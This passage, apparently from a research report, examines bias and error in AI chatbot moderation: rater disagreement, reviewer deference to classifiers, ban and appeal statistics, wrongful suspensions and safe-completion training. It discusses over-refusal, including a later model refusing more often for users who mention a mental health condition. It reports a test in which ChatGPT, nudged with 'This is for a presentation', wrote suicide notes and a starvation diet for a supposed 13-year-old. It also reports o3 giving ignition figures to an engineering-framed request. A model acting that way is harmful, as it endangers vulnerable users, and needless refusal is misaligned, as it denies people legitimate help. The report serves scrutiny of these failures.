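Many disagreements among these raters can fairly be described as differences in values rather than bias. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) describes DICES as a dataset that treats differences of opinion as diversity. There is no factual answer to how blunt a chatbot should be with a distressed user, and the two mental health experts may both have had good reasons for their scores.

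But some disagreements are about facts. A rater who reads a greeting as a threat has misunderstood it. One way to tell these disagreements from disagreements about values is to give raters the missing information and see whether they still disagree. Telling raters about dialect changed many of their answers in 2019, which suggests that ignorance caused some of the original disagreement. The mental health experts already had the relevant training, so more information probably would not have made them agree.

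A company must either flag a message or let it pass, even when people's values differ on whether it is acceptable. If the usage policy states the company's choice, a label that contradicts the policy is an error. If the policy doesn't cover the case, raters apply their own values, and the classifier then applies those values to every user. Raters who dislike swearing could produce a classifier that burdens people who swear casually, even if none of the raters is prejudiced against them. Disagreement among raters does not prove bias, but a company that settles it by majority vote is choosing to enforce the majority's standard.

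### Time, context and language in review

Most serious penalties follow a staff review of the flag. If reviewers clear a smaller share of false flags for a group that the classifier already wrongly flags more often, they widen the gap in errors. Review usually comes too late to help with a blocked reply. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* notes that no human moderator is involved when a chatbot generates its answer. A reviewer might save the nurse's account, but she would still have gone without the answer when she needed it.

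The most detailed evidence on professional reviewers comes from Snapchat. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 of its moderators each judge 2,400 English posts. The moderators averaged about 18 seconds per post. At a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is enough to read about 75 words, which would cover a short post but not the nurse's ten minutes of earlier questions about infusion pumps. Chatbot companies may give their reviewers more time.

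Without explanations to help them, individual moderators agreed with the reference labels between 73% and 92% of the time. The outcome of a user's case could therefore depend on which moderator reviewed it. *Venire* (2024), which describes a review system for online communities, also notes that moderators disagree at "modest, but concerning rates" and that one person usually makes the decision.

The Snapchat moderators said that slang, unfamiliar words or symbols, and missing cultural context were the most common reasons they felt unsure in their regular work. These problems are more likely to affect users whose background differs from the reviewer's. Someone reviewing a chatbot conversation can read the rest of it, which may supply some context, but people rarely explain their slang to a chatbot that seems to understand it.

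Reviewers need help to judge posts in a language they can't read, and social networks have spread their moderators very unevenly across languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets and moderators review those at the top. It used 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, labelled by trained native speakers. With the number of moderators Twitter reported for each language, the simulated system meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese "effectively unmoderated".

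This gap comes from the simulation. When the researchers checked which hateful tweets had disappeared after five months, they found no detectable relationship with language, because about 80% were still online overall. Their result shows how staffing could produce unequal protection, but it provides little evidence about false flags. OpenAI and Anthropic may distribute their reviewers differently, since they mostly check private conversations for many kinds of harm.

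### Deference to a machine's verdict

Reviewers also see cases that a classifier has already flagged as suspicious. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it, could lead them to uphold the classifier's mistakes.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments, in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules. A mistaken flag under a usage policy is usually more like the second kind of error, because the reviewer has to see why the rule does not apply.

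People with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Participants rejected fewer of the AI's answers when they had to supply the correct figure themselves. By analogy, requiring reviewers to give a written reason for clearing a flag, but not for upholding one, might discourage them from clearing flags. Slower participants caught more errors once the analysis accounted for other differences, but they also rejected more correct answers. Without that adjustment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy.

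Beck and colleagues attributed every suggestion to AI, so their experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted a human colleague less. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made that comparison in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, where education experts reviewed identical student work alongside a deliberately inaccurate score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was attributed to AI rather than a person. A harsh score resembles a false flag because in both cases the reviewer has to correct an automated judgment that is too severe.

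Experience and realistic conditions seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine studies that found the bias used similar conditions, and their evidence for it was much weaker.

The Snapchat experiment fits this pattern. Calabrese and colleagues showed moderators some harmless posts with false explanations of why they broke the rules, and these explanations did not significantly reduce accuracy. But 90% of the posts in the experiment did break the rules, so a moderator who approved every flag would have been right 90% of the time. Where violations are rare, more than half of the flags may be false, and approving them all would do far more harm.

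Automated flags can also make review fairer. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions of Wikipedia, where volunteers often scrutinise newcomers and unregistered editors more closely. The study compared edits just above and just below the arbitrary thresholds at which software flags an edit as probably damaging. These edits should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in how volunteers treat them is probably due to the flag.

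Flags made volunteers more likely to undo an edit, especially one by an established editor. The flags apparently drew volunteers' attention to bad edits by editors they would otherwise have trusted. Other editors were also less likely to reverse a decision about a flagged edit. This could mean the decisions were better, or that the other editors deferred to the flag too.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied 50 people who judged disputes between customers and merchants. Participants tended to favour merchants, the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as AI-generated reduced most of their biases but amplified a few. The researchers had based the suggestions on real moderators' judgements, so the benefit may have come from good advice rather than anything particular to AI.

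None of these controlled studies involved reviewers at a chatbot company, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether such reviewers defer to automated flags. The closest evidence, from Snapchat, is reassuring about professional reviewers, but the flags they saw were unusually accurate. It is therefore unknown whether reviewers at OpenAI or Anthropic correct their classifiers' biases or pass them on.

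### Language models as raters and reviewers

Companies increasingly replace human raters and reviewers with language models. In The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), 13 professional moderators warned that social networks and other platforms were replacing staff faster than AI could learn the work. Moderators have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they also see mistakes that outsiders miss.

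A model does not get tired, and a company can set it to give nearly the same verdict each time it sees the same text. It can also read a long conversation in seconds and work in languages that none of the company's staff speak. But it can also repeat the same mistake every time. Suppose each of three reviewers upholds 10% of false flags. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will uphold only 2.8%. If the reviewers are three copies of a model that always make the same mistakes, the vote will still uphold 10%.

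Different models may share errors too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared how people and two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, labeled the themes in conversations about Covid-19. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama 3.1, but agreement between the two models was 0.62. A second model's agreement with a flag is therefore weaker evidence than a second person's might be. However, the task was not moderation. People also disagreed with each other about the labels, so the models were not necessarily wrong when they differed from the majority.

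Some evidence suggests that the same moderation cases are difficult for people and models. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that three leading models used more reasoning on decisions that took people longer. This does not show that models and people reach the same wrong answers, but it gives little reason to expect that cases that confuse human reviewers will be easy for models.

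Models can also disagree about particular groups. A study reported in PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* found that some models needed much stronger language to label a statement about one group as hate speech than a statement about another. Switching models could change which group gets more false flags, even if the written policy stayed the same.

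A person who checks a model's labels may not judge them independently. When Schroeder and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's suggested labels, the share of those labels that a majority of raters also chose rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The raters felt more confident but did not work faster.

These assisted labels made the model look better. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers measured it against raters who had seen its suggestions, although the model had not changed. A chatbot company could similarly overestimate its classifier's performance if it tested the classifier against labels from staff who had already seen its verdicts, and the test would not detect any bias the staff had accepted.

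## What ban statistics and reported cases show

Nobody has published a test of the reviewers at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the companies release some totals, and some users describe their bans in public. Anthropic's totals are more complete. Anthropic (2025) first published a ban total in February of that year, and the company has added one for each half-year since.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
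|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

*Percentages calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the ban reversed.*

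In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day. It does not break the totals down by users' language, country or other characteristics, so they cannot show whether mistaken bans affect one group more than others.

### Why the number of bans rose

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and gives no explanation alongside the figures. It may have begun counting more kinds of ban in late 2025, which could help explain why bans roughly doubled then, but not the much larger rise that followed. Anthropic's August 2025 update lists only breaches of the usage policy as grounds for a ban, while Anthropic's January 2026 update, which covers late 2025, adds breaches of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy. Anthropic (2026) kept that wording in July.

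Growth in use probably accounts for some of the increase in bans. Anthropic's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose even more steeply, from 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 to 15,079 reports a year later, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. Most of the later reports came from hash matching, which checks uploads against a database of known images, so a stricter reading of the rules probably explains little of the rise. More uploads, broader scanning or a larger database are more likely causes.

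Automated accounts may affect these figures more than anything else. A spammer with a script can open thousands of accounts, and each one Anthropic closes adds as much to the total as a ban on an individual user. Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million bans hit automated accounts whose owners never appealed. Then about 28% of the other banned users appealed and 3% got their accounts back, compared with 3.5% and 0.4% if none of the bans hit such accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how many people lost an account because of something they wrote to Claude.

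### What the overturn rate measures

An overturn rate of 11% does not mean that 11% of bans were wrong. Let *W* be the number of wrongful bans, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. If the company never reverses a correct ban, the number of reversals is *R* = *W* × *a* × *s*, and so

*W* = *R* / (*a* × *s*)

*R* is 42,000 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic does not publish estimates of *a* or *s*, and different assumptions about them give very different answers.

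| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The overturn rate equals the share of bans that were wrongful only if the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win (*a* × *s*) matches the share of all banned users who appeal, which was 3.5%. This would be true if wrongly banned users appealed as often as everyone else and always won, or if 7% of them appealed and half of those appeals succeeded. Innocent people probably appeal more often than spammers, which would make the overturn rate an overestimate. Mistaken bans that reviewers uphold would have the opposite effect.

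The formula also counts every reversal as a corrected mistake, but a company may restore people who did break a rule. Google banned some customers for connecting to Antigravity, its AI coding service, through other companies' tools. In *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an employee announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts" in response to feedback. One customer who had lost access wrote in the same thread that they had connected such a tool and accepted that it was their mistake. If Anthropic is similarly lenient, some of its 42,000 reversals did not correct an error.

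Timing can also distort the reversal rate, because reviewers may decide an appeal in a later half-year than it arrived. For example, if 100,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, reviewers had reversed 14% of the appeals they had decided.

The jump in the reversal rate from about 3% to 11% is therefore hard to interpret. More wrongful bans would raise the rate, but so would more careful review, a more forgiving standard or one large mistake. For example, if Anthropic had wrongly banned 30,000 people in one faulty sweep and reinstated them all on appeal, it would have reversed 12,000 of the other 368,000 appeals, or 3.3%, the same rate as in the previous half-year.

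Social networks and other online platforms reverse a larger share of contested decisions than Anthropic does. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in February 2026 that users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and that platforms had overturned 30% of them. That figure includes content removals as well as suspensions, and removals may be easier to reverse or more often wrong, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate.

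A breakdown by country would not by itself show whether enforcement is biased. In the invented example below, a company makes the same number of mistakes about users in each of two countries. Users in country B appeal less often, perhaps because the form is in a foreign language, and reviewers who depend on machine translation recognise fewer of the mistakes.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
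| Wrongful bans | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correctly banned users who appeal | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Bans reversed, all of them wrongful | 800 | 100 |
| Overturn rate | 27% | 5% |

Users in country B suffer just as many wrongful bans as users in country A but get far fewer of them reversed, so the overturn rates alone could make the company look far more careless with country A.

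### What OpenAI publishes, and the EU reports

OpenAI does not publish comparable worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals, so outsiders cannot calculate even a crude overturn rate for ChatGPT. For the first half of 2026, its transparency page lists 620 government requests for account information without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, along with its child safety reports.

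EU law requires both companies to publish more about the parts of their services that the law covers. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT and its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. It sorts the company's actions by type of violation, method of detection and penalty. The totals include warnings and repeated counts, so they do not show how many people lost their accounts.

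OpenAI files each user report under the category the user chose, even if its staff found a violation of another kind or none at all. The table of user reports therefore shows what people complained about rather than which violations OpenAI confirmed.

The response times for broad categories can also mislead. OpenAI calculates the median time for each subcategory and then takes the median of those medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose users wait one hour in a subcategory with 10,000 reports, 48 hours in one with five, and 72 hours in one with three. OpenAI's method would give 48 hours for the whole category, although almost all users waited one hour.

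EU governments sent OpenAI no orders to act against illegal content in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI says all the moderation it did on its own initiative in 2024 enforced its own terms, not the law. A mistaken flag in these data is therefore a misapplication of OpenAI's own rules, which OpenAI itself interprets.

OpenAI's 2024 report has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" but gives no error rate. OpenAI says in that section that human raters periodically check samples of its automated systems' decisions. If OpenAI records the results, it could estimate how often those systems are wrong and perhaps compare error rates across languages.

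Anthropic's EU report covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that the company believes the law covers. Anthropic considers parts of the EU's standard template a poor fit for a chatbot. The report also includes web addresses that an outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions, so some entries concern websites rather than users. Neither company compares error rates between countries or groups of users in the text accompanying its EU data.

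### Unanswered reports of harmful replies

Bans and appeals concern what users do, but people can also complain about what a chatbot writes. CCDH tested how OpenAI handles such complaints. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, "Mimi", and used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to open an account in Ireland. They talked to GPT-5 on 16 September 2025, sometimes adding "This is for a presentation" when the chatbot did not readily comply.

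ChatGPT wrote fictional suicide notes, listed things Mimi might consider when choosing a time and place to die, and gave a five-day plan of about 500 calories a day. It attached warnings to some of this and offered to turn it into slides. The next day, the researchers individually reported the 20 replies they judged most harmful, then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks.

OpenAI answered once, after seven days. According to CCDH, the answer did not identify which of the 20 reports it concerned, address the harmful content or offer any further steps. Brandstätter (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* that the result fell short of baseline expectations for such systems.

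The test is good evidence that OpenAI's form could leave a child's report of serious material unanswered, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so a single fault or decision could explain the 19 that got no reply. Even if the reports had been independent, one reply in 20 would be compatible with a true response rate anywhere from almost 0% to about 25%. OpenAI may also have examined some reports without replying, since the researchers checked only the inbox.

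CCDH did not compare Mimi with anyone else. An adult might have waited just as long, and a child writing in Polish might have received no answer. Researchers would have to send matched reports from several kinds of users to find a difference between groups.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions of June 2026

The clearest admission of wrongful suspensions by a chatbot company came from OpenAI on 5 June 2026. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), from the monitoring service Pulsetic, reproduces OpenAI's status notices. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm and acknowledged at 3:19 pm that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It said at 4:09 pm that its services had recovered, but at 9:19 pm it was still finding more affected users. It marked the problem as resolved at 6:16 the next morning, almost 17 hours after the first notice.

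OpenAI did not say what had gone wrong, how many people it had suspended, or how it told the mistaken suspensions from correct ones made at about the same time. This matters to users who were banned around the time of the incident. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a student posting as Kanon0917 described losing access that day and waiting while others got their accounts back. The student had kept paper outlines and research data analyses in ChatGPT. An employee asked for the case number and moved the discussion to a private support ticket, so the outcome is not public.

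*Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) is by another user, who believed that appealing quickly had kept him from getting his account back. He was an American living in the Baltics, so he woke before most users in the United States. By his account, he appealed at once and received an automatic reply that the decision stood. Later that day OpenAI told users to wait while it fixed the problem, and it restored the accounts of those who had not appealed. Support then told him that it could not override or re-examine a final decision.

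An OpenAI employee disputed part of this, replying that the company had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspensions and that a specialised team had reviewed his case manually. Madbaron thought his ban had "probably" come on a Thursday, and the mass suspensions came on Friday 5 June, so the dates may support OpenAI. But the same fault could already have begun by then. Madbaron also quoted an earlier email in which support sympathised with users whose appeals came up "before a broader fix was in place".

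Whether or not this ban was justified, a rule that makes the first appeal final can put people who appeal early at a disadvantage. If a company discovers a fault only after rejecting some appeals, the people it rejected need another way to regain access. People in time zones where the fault occurs during the day would be more likely to appeal before the company's American staff had noticed it.

More complaints followed around 25 June. In the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, one customer lost an expensive subscription account despite having approval under Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI programme for security work. Another user reported losing an account despite the same approval. A third wrote that OpenAI had accused them of "Cyber Abuse" and rejected their appeal within ten minutes.

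Another customer, cucumberEl, had paid OpenAI for more than three years and received only automated rejections (*Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*). In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25*, onect (2026) was still waiting for a decision when an employee said that each appeal needed a thorough review and that the company could not give a timeline. A rejection in ten minutes is hard to reconcile with a thorough review, though a person can look at a case briefly in less time than that.

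At least one of these bans was a mistake. A user in the thread about security work quoted an email from OpenAI that read, "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access." The company restored the account, but on the free tier, although the user had paid on 7 June. Others asked whether this had happened on a first appeal or after a rejection, but the user did not answer in the posts that followed.

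Several users linked their bans to other faults at the time. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) acknowledged a billing error on 25 June. In a separate notice, OpenAI admitted that its abuse and fraud systems were "incorrectly rate limiting certain accounts" that used Codex, its coding tool. Neither notice mentions wrongful bans. An employee wrote in the forum that the company was investigating the reported bans, but the thread contains no later explanation of the cause.

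These cases show that OpenAI sometimes suspends people by mistake and that its penalties can outlast the mistake. They also make it likely that some valid appeals fail, although OpenAI has not conceded this in any of the cases. They do not give an error rate, because ten complaints might represent every wrongful ban or a tiny fraction of them, and some of the people complaining may have broken a rule without admitting it.

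Forum posts are an even poorer guide to bias against a group. The two cases involving approved security users might show that OpenAI's classifiers confuse authorised testing with crime, or they might reflect how common security specialists are on a forum for developers. A wrongly banned student who uses ChatGPT on her phone and speaks no English would probably never post there. Employees offered to look into several of the cases because they saw them on the forum, so users who know where to complain may get extra attention.

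### The unexplained closures of November 2026

A larger wave of complaints began on 7 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. They came from individual subscribers paying $200 a month, teams that shared an account and people with free developer accounts. Most said OpenAI had not emailed them before they lost access. One user reported losing a Pro account after five years. ChatGPT was not yet four years old, so that description was inaccurate unless the account began with OpenAI's earlier developer service.

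The Chinese news site ifeng described individual cases in more detail in *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026). One banned Pro subscriber belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity and protected his account with a physical security key. He suspected that OpenAI had banned him because he connected through VPN servers in different regions. OpenAI's support account did not give the reason for the ban and said it could not handle appeals in a public forum.

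OpenAI told another subscriber that it had banned him because his account appeared to be connected to one it had closed earlier. He denied ever having had another account and appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. Outsiders cannot check his denial. But if OpenAI links accounts through shared devices or payment cards, an honest person might be unable to prove that the other account belonged to someone else.

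Many of the explanations circulating for the bans have little to do with what people asked ChatGPT. *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), lists the accounts supposedly hit hardest: subscriptions bought in countries with lower prices, accounts registered in bulk, shared cards and devices, resold access, and accounts suspected of collecting ChatGPT's replies to train a rival model. The article does not say how anyone established this pattern. It adds that OpenAI had recently limited how many paid accounts could use one device, which makes a campaign against resellers plausible.

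If the list is right, some honest users who share a card or computer may have lost their accounts along with the resellers, but no published data show how many.

Sina reported complaints from Chinese developer communities. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so some of those users may have lost access under a regional rule that OpenAI applied correctly.

When the complaints appeared, OpenAI did not publish a common explanation for the closures or say how many there were. As 凤凰网 pointed out, the known cases do not prove that the closures were part of one campaign, and no one had confirmed whether any were mistakes. The closures got more press coverage than the June suspensions, but they are weaker evidence of wrongful enforcement because OpenAI admitted the error in June.

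Sina also claimed that Anthropic had carried out several waves of bans during the year, including cutting off a company with three million users overnight and closing more than 60 paid accounts at once. The article includes no explanation from Anthropic for either event. A few episodes like these, followed by mass reinstatements, could raise the overturn rate as in the hypothetical sweep of 30,000 accounts, but nobody has shown that this happened.

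### Google's admitted error

Google's best-known mistake came from a security system and affected a customer who was trying to use AI. On 28 November 2026, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Antigravity had required him to verify his identity before using its models, and that he lost the account while trying to do so. Millions of people saw the post. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google DeepMind, publicly promised that the company would fix such problems, and Noah had his account back within a day.

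Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that had "nothing to do with AI usage". It blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. It said that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally receive a warning and lose access only to that service. If Google's account is accurate, the case is not evidence that its AI rules or classifiers are too strict, although many developers took it that way.

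A false flag can do more harm when a single login covers a company's chatbot and many of its other services. Someone wrongly banned from Claude loses the chatbot and their saved work. A wrongful Google suspension can also lock them out of their email, their photographs, and other sites where they sign in with Google.

Another developer, Ed Andersen, said Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended him from YouTube's programme for paying creators. As the story spread, people said he had lost his whole Google account, which he had not claimed. Viral stories can become less accurate as people retell them, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often such errors occur.

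Noah's quick recovery is weak evidence of how appeals go for less visible users. Sharma notes that Noah had a viral post and the attention of a Google employee, while most people have only the appeal form. Google has promised to let more users restore suspended accounts themselves by confirming a code sent to their phones. This would help people who still have the phone number they registered, but probably not migrants who have changed numbers.

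### Tumbler Ridge and the pressure to act sooner

In the cases above, companies acted against people who said they had done nothing wrong. After the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, OpenAI was criticized for doing too little. Its abuse detection systems had flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company banned the account but did not alert the police.

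On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured. Sam Altman later apologized, and the German broadcaster DW reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

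The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT either. Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI revealed that she had opened a second account, which it discovered only after the police published her name (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said that under its revised rules it would have referred her messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026).

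The victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the beginning of September. The survivors argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account (The New York Times, 2026). A company facing dozens of such claims has a strong incentive to report more people, and to do so sooner.

No one can judge from this one case how far the threshold for police referrals should fall. If OpenAI had banned 1,000 people that year for messages as worrying as Van Rootselaar's, and only she had gone on to attack anyone, a rule loose enough to refer her would also have sent the police to 999 others. Some of those visits might have prevented a suicide or another crime, while others would have frightened people who posed no danger, such as novelists and angry teenagers. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar accounts it closed without a referral, so outsiders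 can't weigh the lives a lower threshold might save against the false alarms it would cause.

The second account creates a similar dilemma for bans. To keep dangerous users out, OpenAI has to recognise them when they return with a new email address. That means acting on weaker signs that two accounts belong to the same person, which leads to some mistaken bans. The subscriber who lost his account in November over an alleged link to a stranger's may have been banned by mistake, or he may have been evading a ban.

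## Ways to reduce and measure unequal enforcement

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces either false flags or missed violations but increases the other. Better training data can reduce both because it helps the classifier tell permitted chats from violations. Other remedies change what the chatbot says in doubtful cases or give wrongly banned users a better chance of getting their accounts back.

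### Retraining classifiers and moving thresholds

If a classifier has learned to treat words like "Jewish" or "gay" as signs of abuse, its developers can add pairs of training texts that differ only in the group they mention. "I'm proud of my Jewish family" and "I'm proud of my Norwegian family" are both harmless, so the group's name no longer helps predict the label. Developers can also penalise the classifier during training whenever it scores the two texts differently. Software can swap the names easily, but some swaps change the meaning. For example, replacing "Jews" with "Norwegians" in an abusive joke about gas chambers makes it confusing instead, so someone has to check that both texts deserve the same label.

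Adding dialect to the training data nearly closed the gap in Kim, Choi and Kim's image filter, but training on Arabic and Hindi did not do the same for PolyGuard. Labelling good examples also takes a lot of work. If five fluent raters labelled each text, 10,000 texts in each of 20 languages would require a million judgements.

Raising the classifier's threshold for one group requires no retraining. In the earlier invented example, the classifier caught 95% of violations in both groups but wrongly flagged 0.1% of group A's permitted chats and 0.2% of group B's. If the scores of permitted chats and violations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that halves group B's false-flag rate catches only 92.4% of group B's violations. Per million group B chats, that is 999 fewer false flags and 26 more missed violations. The change does more harm than good if a miss is over 38 times as harmful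 as a false flag, which is plausible for death threats but not for most spam.

Critics of separate thresholds consider it unequal treatment to flag only one of two messages with the same score because the senders belong to different groups. Defenders reply that a common threshold is already stricter for B if the classifier misreads its dialect. Separate thresholds also have practical problems. The company would have to know each user's group, and abusers could pretend to belong to the one with the higher threshold. Members of B would also lose some protection if they are often the targets of threats written in their own dialect.

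A threshold based on race also carries legal risks, because it deliberately treats customers differently by race, even if the aim is to correct an error. A threshold based on the language of a message is easier to defend, since the company can set it to match the classifier's accuracy in that language. Changing the written policy can have an effect similar to moving a threshold, as Chance and Chang found when they added a sentence about reclaimed slurs.

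Checking flagged chats more carefully before any penalty can remove many false flags at a moderate cost. For example, the classifier that makes 950 correct flags and 999 false ones in a million chats has a precision of 49%. If a reasoning model or a trained reviewer then clears 90% of the false flags and upholds 95% of the correct ones, about 100 false flags and 900 correct ones remain. Precision rises to 90%, but about 48 more violations go unpunished. The check covers fewer than 2,000 chats, so even if it costs 100 times as much per chat as the classifier, it adds about a fifth to the total cost.

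A second model may make the same mistakes as the classifier, so a company that also wants to narrow a gap between groups might do better to send flagged messages written in a dialect to reviewers who know that dialect.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed how its chatbot handles doubtful requests when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company had trained earlier models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave detailed figures for igniting a fireworks material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same figures.

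The new method, safe-completion, judges the reply instead of the user's intent. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During training, two grading models score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. A completely safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows.

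Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two otherwise similar models. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. Three to five people judged each pair of replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
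| Test model trained on safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

*The helpfulness figures leave out ties.*

The remaining failures were also milder. In a separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in an automated test on about 9,000 prompts, the safe-completion test model did slightly worse than its counterpart on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The researchers think these extra failures were probably minor.

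The evidence on false refusals is weaker because the study reports helpfulness scores but no false-refusal rate. The automated grader gave flat refusals 1 point out of 4 and gave 2 points to safety advice that didn't address the task. In the controlled experiment, scores rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from politer and more informative refusals. Refusals on social issues also fell between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but safe-completion was only one of many differences between those models.

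In principle, the method should also reduce bias, because a nurse who doesn't sound like a professional could get the same safe overview as one who does, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare groups of users. Their policy still requires a refusal when someone clearly states harmful intent, so a model that mistakes slang for a threat could still refuse. The user's identity also still seems to matter. Yildirim found in 2026 that GPT 5.2, a later OpenAI model, refused harmful tasks more often when the user mentioned a mental health condition.

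Equal treatment may also mean everyone gets less help. GPT-5 withheld the ignition figures even from the user whose request read like an engineering exercise, and suggested consulting the manufacturer and official standards. That is safer, but a licensed fireworks technician would have found o3 more useful. Partial answers also make bias harder to detect. If one nurse gets a dose range and another gets only a list of overdose symptoms, a count of refusals will show no difference. Researchers therefore need to compare how completely the model answered.

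### Notice, reasons and a new reviewer

A useful notice to someone who has lost an account would include the message or behaviour at issue, the rule applied and whether software made the decision. The nurse could then explain her question about opioids instead of guessing what she had done. OpenAI says only that it "may reassess" a decision after an appeal.

Giving an appeal to a new reviewer helps most when the original mistake was random, and least when both reviewers misunderstand the user's dialect. A reviewer with the relevant language or professional knowledge would therefore help, as would hiding the first decision until the new reviewer has reached their own. No chatbot company has published measurements of the effect of any of these changes.

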